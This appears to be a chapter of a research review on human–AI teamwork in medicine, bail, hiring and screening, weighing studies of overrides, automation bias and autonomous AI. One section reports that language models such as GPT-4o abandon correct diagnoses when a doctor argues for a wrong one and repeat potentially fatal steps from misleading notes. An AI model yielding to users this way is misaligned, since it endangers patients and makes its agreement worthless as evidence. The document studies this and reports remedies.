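Reading studies may exaggerate AI's lead over radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In reading experiments with standard mammograms, the pooled AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for human readers. But AI did no better than the decisions the original radiologists had made on consecutive women in real screening programmes. One possible reason is that cancers are more common in reading studies. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, an Iranian reading study by Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), 20% of the cases were cancers, whereas real screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. Radiologists may also read less carefully when no patient depends on the result.

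### When readers overrule the AI in breast screening

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and other readers settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. Some centres arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. The study replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms of 45,602 women, and 22 readers then arbitrated in pairs. It checked the results against actual cancers rather than expert opinion, and included cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later.

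Before arbitration, sensitivity was 65.4% and specificity was 88.2%, counting every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI. After arbitration, sensitivity fell to 49.2% and specificity rose to 96.8%. The arbitrators prevented about 3,900 false alarms but dismissed about 117 flagged cancers, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

The AI had flagged 93 of the cancers that the arbitrators dropped. Doctors had originally found 80 of these only after that round of screening, so the AI offered a chance to catch them earlier. A related study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates that using AI as the second reader would raise detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women before arbitration. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that much of this gain could disappear once people review the AI's recalls.

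Some of those decisions were more reasonable than they look. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to overrule it. In another 24 cases, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

The figures before arbitration include the first reader's recalls, so they don't show how the AI performed alone. Warren and colleagues plot that separately. The decisions were about past mammograms, so they affected nobody's care. To find out whether earlier detection would have helped these women, researchers would have to follow patients whose care depends on the AI, as they did in the Swedish screening trial covered in a later section.

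## Where the loss arises between a person and a good AI

When the British arbitrators dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged, the loss came at the end of the process, but it can also come much earlier. Someone who gives the AI all the facts of a case and copies its answer will do as well as the AI alone. A person can do worse only by giving the AI a poorer version of the case or by replacing some of its right answers with wrong ones. Accepting the AI's errors or paying less attention can't make the team do worse than the AI alone, but it does mean the person misses the chance to correct the AI.

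### Facts that never reach the AI

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, led from the University of Oxford, of what happens when ordinary people have to describe a case to the AI themselves. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and imagined they were the patient. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

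Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one of these conditions. One group of participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

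The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone (%) | Relevant condition, model alone (%) | Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation (%) | Relevant condition in the user's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 | under 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 | under 34.5 |
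| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 | under 34.5 |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost while people were describing the case, and at least another 34 between the model's replies and the user's final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with language models. If a third of the language model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

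The scoring may exaggerate the gap on this question. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list had a better chance of including a match, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the level of care is a fairer comparison because it had a single right answer. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance.

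Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the possible answers. The models also made mistakes that had little to do with the user. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

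Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Developers often test medical chatbots without recruiting people, and two common methods would have missed these problems. One is to use questions from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The other is to have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right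 level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real users did.

The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients using GPT-4o chose the right level of care 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. One reason is that the simulated patients behaved almost identically. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people differ in what they think is worth mentioning, how they phrase it and which suggestion they believe. A language model playing a patient probably also describes its symptoms more completely than most people do, though the study didn't test this.

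Novices can lose much less when they don't have to describe anything. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people and the AI read the same text, people using the AI scored only four points below the AI alone.

The three language models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. That would address only part of the loss, because in about half or more of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer still didn't include one.

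### Right answers that people discard

Experts can understand an AI's answer and still not use it. In the nephrology trial, participants often gave a wrong diagnosis even after GPT-5 had shown them the right one. One possible cause is that experts give the AI's evidence too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seemed to do. Another is overconfidence, which a later section describes among fact-checkers.

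People may also lose confidence in an AI after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people who had to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human.

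This reaction is harmful because even a very good algorithm makes visible mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, a user will more likely than not see an error within the first seven cases. A user who then relies on their own judgement, which is right 75% of the time, goes from one error in ten cases to one in four.

People don't always distrust algorithms, however. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first says 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

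The two findings are compatible because the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe is strongest after people have watched the algorithm at work. Logg and colleagues also note that people generally give advice too little weight, whatever its source, so someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a colleague's and still use too little of it.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Researchers can measure automation bias, the tendency to give an AI's advice too much weight, by making the advice wrong on purpose. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic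 lung disease each were to be a cause.

The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). By these figures, the AI's average benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five came from a biased model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

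*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the inexperienced readers therefore corrected some of the AI's errors.

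*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of the same problem with a language model. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, with similar shares in both groups.

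The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The doctors still resisted many of the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of all cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have done better with no advice.

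### Less effort with a better AI

People who trust an AI may stop checking its answers. Dell'Acqua (2022) presents a simple model of this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A person can accept the AI's answer without effort, or put in the effort to study the case and be certain of getting it right. They study it only if the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the value of a right decision, exceeds the effort required.

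Suppose that studying a case is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With an AI that has a 25% chance of being wrong on each case, the person studies every case and is always right. With a better AI that has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the person never studies a case and is right 95% of the time, so the team does worse with the better AI. But the team never does worse than the AI alone in this model, because people either copy its answer or improve on it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model excludes overconfident people who give too little weight to an AI that is more accurate than they are.

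The paper also reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each decided which of 44 job applicants to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that tested maths skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three systems, and those with AI knew roughly how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

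| AI | AI alone (% correct) | How often recruiters followed it (%) | Recruiters (% correct) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72 | 20 |
| Weaker | 75 | 53 | 75 | 30 |
| Better | 85 | 74 | 74 | 19 |
| Perfect | 100 | 85 | 85 | 19 |

The recruiters' accuracy in the table is the score without AI plus the experiment's estimated effects. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) uses the same method for the two imperfect systems.

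The experiment gives only weak evidence for its well-known finding that recruiters did worse with the better AI. The difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.5). On a second measure, which also took recruiters' confidence into account, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

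The evidence that a good AI reduces effort is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The clear effect came from the weaker AI, which made people take ten seconds longer. Collins adds that the instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two systems and also described them in different words. For instance, they said the weaker one had been performing "well" and the better one "very well", so it is unclear what recruiters were responding to.

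The gap between the recruiters and the AI is much larger. The recruiters were right 74% of the time with an AI that was right 85% of the time. They overrode it in about 26% of cases, and the formula for overrides in the theory section implies that only about 30% of those overrides were right. As Collins points out, they would have scored 85% if they had never overridden the AI.

Every override of the perfect AI was a mistake, so it gives the clearest measure of how often recruiters discarded good advice. The instructions told them it was right more than 99% of the time, and they had practised with it on eight applications, but they still overrode it about 15% of the time. It raised accuracy by 11 points among experienced recruiters and 17 points among less experienced ones, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

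### Opinions that change the AI's answer

A doctor who consults a language model may tell it what they suspect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the model's diagnosis, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models. Some of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 21 versions in total.

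Each version worked on every case 20 times in each of three conditions: without notes, with an expert's notes, and with misleading notes. The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps. The misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis and listed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose. With both kinds of notes, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

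When the notes were misleading, the model's list included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians had judged that some of the steps proposed in the notes could cause death, and the average version repeated about a third of these steps in at least one of its 20 attempts.

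The expert's notes raised the average by 20.4 points, and all 21 versions improved. But this doesn't show that a doctor and a model make a good team, because the expert's list always included the correct diagnosis. A model could improve just by copying the list, and the expert could have scored 100% on this measure without the model.

Whether a doctor's opinion helps the model depends on how often the doctor is right. Based on the two averages, the gains outweigh the losses if the doctor's list includes the correct diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases. In McDuff and colleagues' study, which used puzzles from the same journal, specialists' unaided lists included the correct diagnosis 34% of the time. The true break-even point is probably higher than 21%, because doctors tend to be right on easier cases, where the model has less to gain.

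Lopez and colleagues also simulated arguments between a doctor and a model. When the doctor argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. It also accepted the correct diagnosis every time the doctor argued for it, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. These experiments measure the effect on the model's answer, not how well the team would have done, because no doctor then decided what to do with that answer.

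### Remedies that researchers have tested

The loss from misleading notes was the simplest to fix. These notes had lowered how often GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the doctor was inexperienced removed the loss, as did adding a line to the notes in which the doctor admitted to being unsure, or doing both. The changes also worked for Gemini 3 Flash and at least partly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models still benefited from expert notes.

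Harmful next steps needed a different safeguard, so the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of its answers. The average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32% to 5%, while 73% of the helpful steps from the expert notes remained.

Bean and colleagues suggest that medical chatbots will need to interview users as doctors do, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. They didn't test this or any other remedy for the losses that occur in conversation.

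Explanations have helped people accept right answers more than they have helped them reject wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the AI. A heatmap could expose a biased model by highlighting, for example, low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

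Other studies of explanations had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. More encouragingly, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations could lead lay readers of radiology reports to the right answer even when both they and the AI had been wrong.

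The effect of training is harder to judge. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate a model's output critically, and the inserted errors still misled them. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to give the same advice to doctors who had taken the course and doctors who hadn't.

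To keep people checking the AI's work, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain or asking people to engage with a case before they see the AI's recommendation. The recruiter experiment tested neither idea.

A more direct remedy for discarded advice is to let people adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues to their 2015 paper, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If they can change a forecast by only a few points, they keep most of the algorithm's accuracy. This works for numerical forecasts but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant, because any change reverses the answer.

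## Results from systems in everyday use

Courts, employers and hospitals have used algorithms in real decisions for years, and their records show what happened to people afterwards. Unlike mistakes in vignette or reading studies, mistakes in these decisions can harm people. A bad bail decision, for example, can put someone in jail needlessly or lead to a crime. The records also cover months or years of practice, so they can show whether people use an AI differently once they know it well.

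Records from systems in everyday use usually lack an AI-alone arm. A court that gives its judges risk scores doesn't decide half of its cases by score alone so that researchers can compare the results. Researchers have to estimate how the AI would have performed by itself, and the human decisions often hide the information they need.

### The selective labels problem

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a crime. Court records eventually show what released defendants did, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty.

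Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) get into trouble. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 8 get into trouble. The judge jailed the other 10, so we can't know how many of them would have got into trouble if released. The algorithm's total could therefore be from 8 to 18, or 10% to 22.5%. It could be much better than the judge or much worse, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

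The uncertainty is just as large in real data. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who had a risk score. Without assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

One solution relies on differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved. They can let the algorithm choose 10 of the 90 to jail, count how many of the remaining 80 got into trouble, and compare that with the number who did among the 80 the strict judge released.

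Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this method among others to compare judges with a machine-learning algorithm. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The study compared judges alone with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show what happens when judges see the algorithm's advice and can reject it.

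### Judges who override a risk score

The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did see such advice. They worked in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, and the data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. As in Burgess's parole formula, each score was the sum of points for facts such as age and earlier convictions.

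Judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may override a score just because they are more lenient than its designers, and leniency is not evidence of how well they predict behaviour. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions with those the score would produce at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the benchmark released the 85% with the lowest scores.

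The researchers estimated how those defendants would have behaved by using the near-random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their records show fairly directly how often such people get into trouble when free. The researchers then fitted a straight line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often the whole group would get into trouble.

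On average, misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points more common among the people judges released than it would have been if the score alone had decided releases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it and 10% did better. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse.

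The paper also estimates, with less certainty, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Releasing everyone would have led to misconduct by an estimated 14.7% of defendants, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges actually released. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, even though judges jailed people with high scores far more often. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

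The results were also similar when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges had a different goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. They did this by counting only violent offences and, separately, by weighting each kind of misconduct by its harm to society.

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. These differences in skill lasted, as a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

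The court's procedure limited what judges could add. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. The report contained facts that the score ignored, such as homelessness or a threat to a witness, but the judges had little chance to learn anything else. Judges who questioned defendants at length might correct a score more successfully.

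### A trial in which the judge did better than the score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a risk score based on a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which doesn't. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without it in the rest. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

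Cash bail counts as a mistake here if the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. How often that happens can't be observed directly because of selective labels, but randomisation still makes it possible to compare the two halves. Both should contain the same share of people who would behave well, so this unknown share cancels out in the comparison. If the judge gives signature bonds to two percentage points more of these people in one half, the judge must be imposing needless cash bail on two points fewer.

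Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had.

The trial had no AI-alone arm, but the researchers could calculate the score's recommendation for every case and the best and worst results it could have produced. These limits were narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, whether or not the judge saw the score. When the researchers counted only new violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also higher. The score was not clearly preferable at any weighting they tried, from treating needless cash bail as a hundredth as bad as missing an offender to treating it as a hundred times as bad. Llama 3, given the same facts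 as the score, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

The judge's overrides therefore helped, which seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. The judge probably did better than the score by being more lenient. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent offence, so by that measure nearly every additional cash bail is an error. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing judge and score at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the score's recommendations unchanged.

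So the judge may have corrected a threshold that was too strict, rather than spotting individuals whom the score had misclassified. A court could correct the threshold once, without needing a judge to adjust for it in each case. The trial doesn't show whether the judge would also have beaten a more lenient version of the score, or how many other judges would have done as well.

Evidence from other courts is inconsistent. The study's supplement, *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describes four before-and-after studies of the same or similar reforms. Two found more releases without more missed court dates or crime, one found fewer missed court dates and less crime, and one found a lasting rise in missed court dates. Some of these courts introduced the score alongside other reforms, so the score's effect is hard to isolate.

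### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers also face a version of the selective labels problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use the rating. Half of workers in these jobs left within about three months, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed.

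The test itself helped. Workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer, after adjustment for differences between locations and periods.

The researchers then looked at what happened when managers overruled it. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. Because some managers had few green applicants to choose from, the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

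Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if exceptions were usually right. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, gives a more direct comparison from the same research. Some green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a yellow one got a job at the firm later, and they stayed about 8% longer than the yellow hires. Records rarely show what happened to the people a human rejected, and here they do so only for those who were still available.

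In the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return for shorter stays.

The main weakness is that the data show who started work, not who received an offer. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception. A location that struggles to attract good applicants could then have both more apparent exceptions and shorter stays. Comparing managers at the same location reduced this problem but didn't remove it entirely.

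The study also doesn't report what share of managers did worse than the test, and no firm hired strictly by the test. It shows that managers who often overruled the test did worse than those who rarely did, but a few well-chosen exceptions might still be better than none.

### Three medical systems in use

Medical field studies provide more evidence about outcomes than about overrides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American hospital system introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, including scans from years before the AI was introduced.

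Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. As they gained experience, the share of flags they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then levelled off. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned from patients' later results that the AI was usually right, or it could be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they have no independent confirmation of whether each patient had a clot.

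Mortality was roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced, but it is a poor test of the radiologists' decisions. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the fall in rejections changed the diagnosis on about 2% of all scans. Untreated clots kill more than 30% of patients, and treated ones fewer than 10%. Even if all the extra accepted flags were correct, 30-day mortality, which was about 5% overall, would have fallen by only around 0.4 percentage points. Changes in the mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic could easily have hidden an effect of that size.

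The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, has a stronger design. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to use a record system with GPT-4o built in, and another 51 to use the same system without it. GPT-4o read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

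Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the language model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the model and 9% in the group without it, so an unusually high or low failure rate there would distort the raw comparison.

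The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of treatment failures. But officers with the model wrote better notes, and reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Better decisions may make little difference to a two-week outcome when 98% of patients avoid treatment failure anyway. A later section covers how critics of human review have used this trial.

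The clearest benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI rated each mammogram's risk of cancer, then two radiologists read those with the highest risk and one radiologist read each of the rest. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had also shown that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

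These percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found then or appearing before the next screening. Finding more slow-growing tumours would raise the figure even if the AI caught no dangerous cancer earlier. A fall in cancers appearing between screenings would be better evidence. These were 12% less common with the AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

None of the three studies tests the AI alone. In Sweden a radiologist still read every mammogram, and in Kenya an officer made every decision. The American hospitals recorded the AI's answer for each scan, but researchers can't measure its accuracy without knowing which patients had clots. The next section covers systems that report results without any human review, which provide more direct evidence.

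### How good the corrections were

The Kenyan researchers did examine how officers responded to the model's advice. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had shown a red signal, its most serious warning. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 include all 195 in which the officer followed the advice fully, the panel considered 521 of the other 805 responses, or 65%, unjustified.

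This is the closest available figure to a count of wrong overrides in the medical field data. It covers only cases that the model rated as serious, and the panel worked from written records. An officer who had met the patient may sometimes have had a good reason for the override that was not in the notes.

Some patients in the pulmonary embolism data had a second scan within 30 days, which allows a weaker check on the first diagnosis. When a radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found a clot on 31%. These figures don't show who was right the first time, because a real clot may have dissolved with treatment and a clot on the second scan may be new. The percentages also appear to come from only a few dozen patients in each group.

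The better evidence on overrides comes from bail, hiring and the Kenyan panel, and in all three, people's corrections usually made things worse. Overrides can help when a tool's threshold is badly set, as in Dane County. Some people can also correct individual cases well, but only about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did.

Banning overrides would improve the average decision in that city but lose the good judges' corrections. To keep those corrections, the court would have to identify the good judges, and it can't do that from how often each judge overrides the score. Meehl proposed counting how often a person's exceptions turn out to be right. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and found their estimates generally too imprecise to rate individuals reliably. A court could also directly check only the overrides that set someone free, because it never finds out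 whether a defendant jailed against the score's advice would have caused trouble.

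## Clinical AI that reports results without a clinician's review

A few medical AI systems send their results to the patient or the record without a clinician reviewing the case, unlike the systems in the Kenyan, Swedish and American hospital studies. They are the closest equivalent in everyday medicine to a study's AI-alone arm. But their trials usually compare the AI with a reference standard rather than with a clinician using the same AI. These trials can show that an AI is good enough to work alone, but they rarely show whether a clinician's review would have improved or worsened its results.

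### From image to result

An autonomous system has to deal with bad images itself, because no reader will notice that a photograph is blurred. IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, is the best-documented example. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works:

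1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the four images show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they aren't, the operator can try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times.
3. Separate detectors look for signs of disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines their outputs.
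4. The system applies a fixed threshold and reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy or that it hasn't.

Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should have another test a year later. If the images are still too poor, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient also goes to a specialist.

A lower threshold would catch more disease but send more healthy people to specialists. The right threshold depends partly on what happens after a missed case. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a missed case can still be caught at next year's test, but someone whose chest X-ray is wrongly reported as normal may not have another X-ray.

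### The trial behind diabetic eye screening

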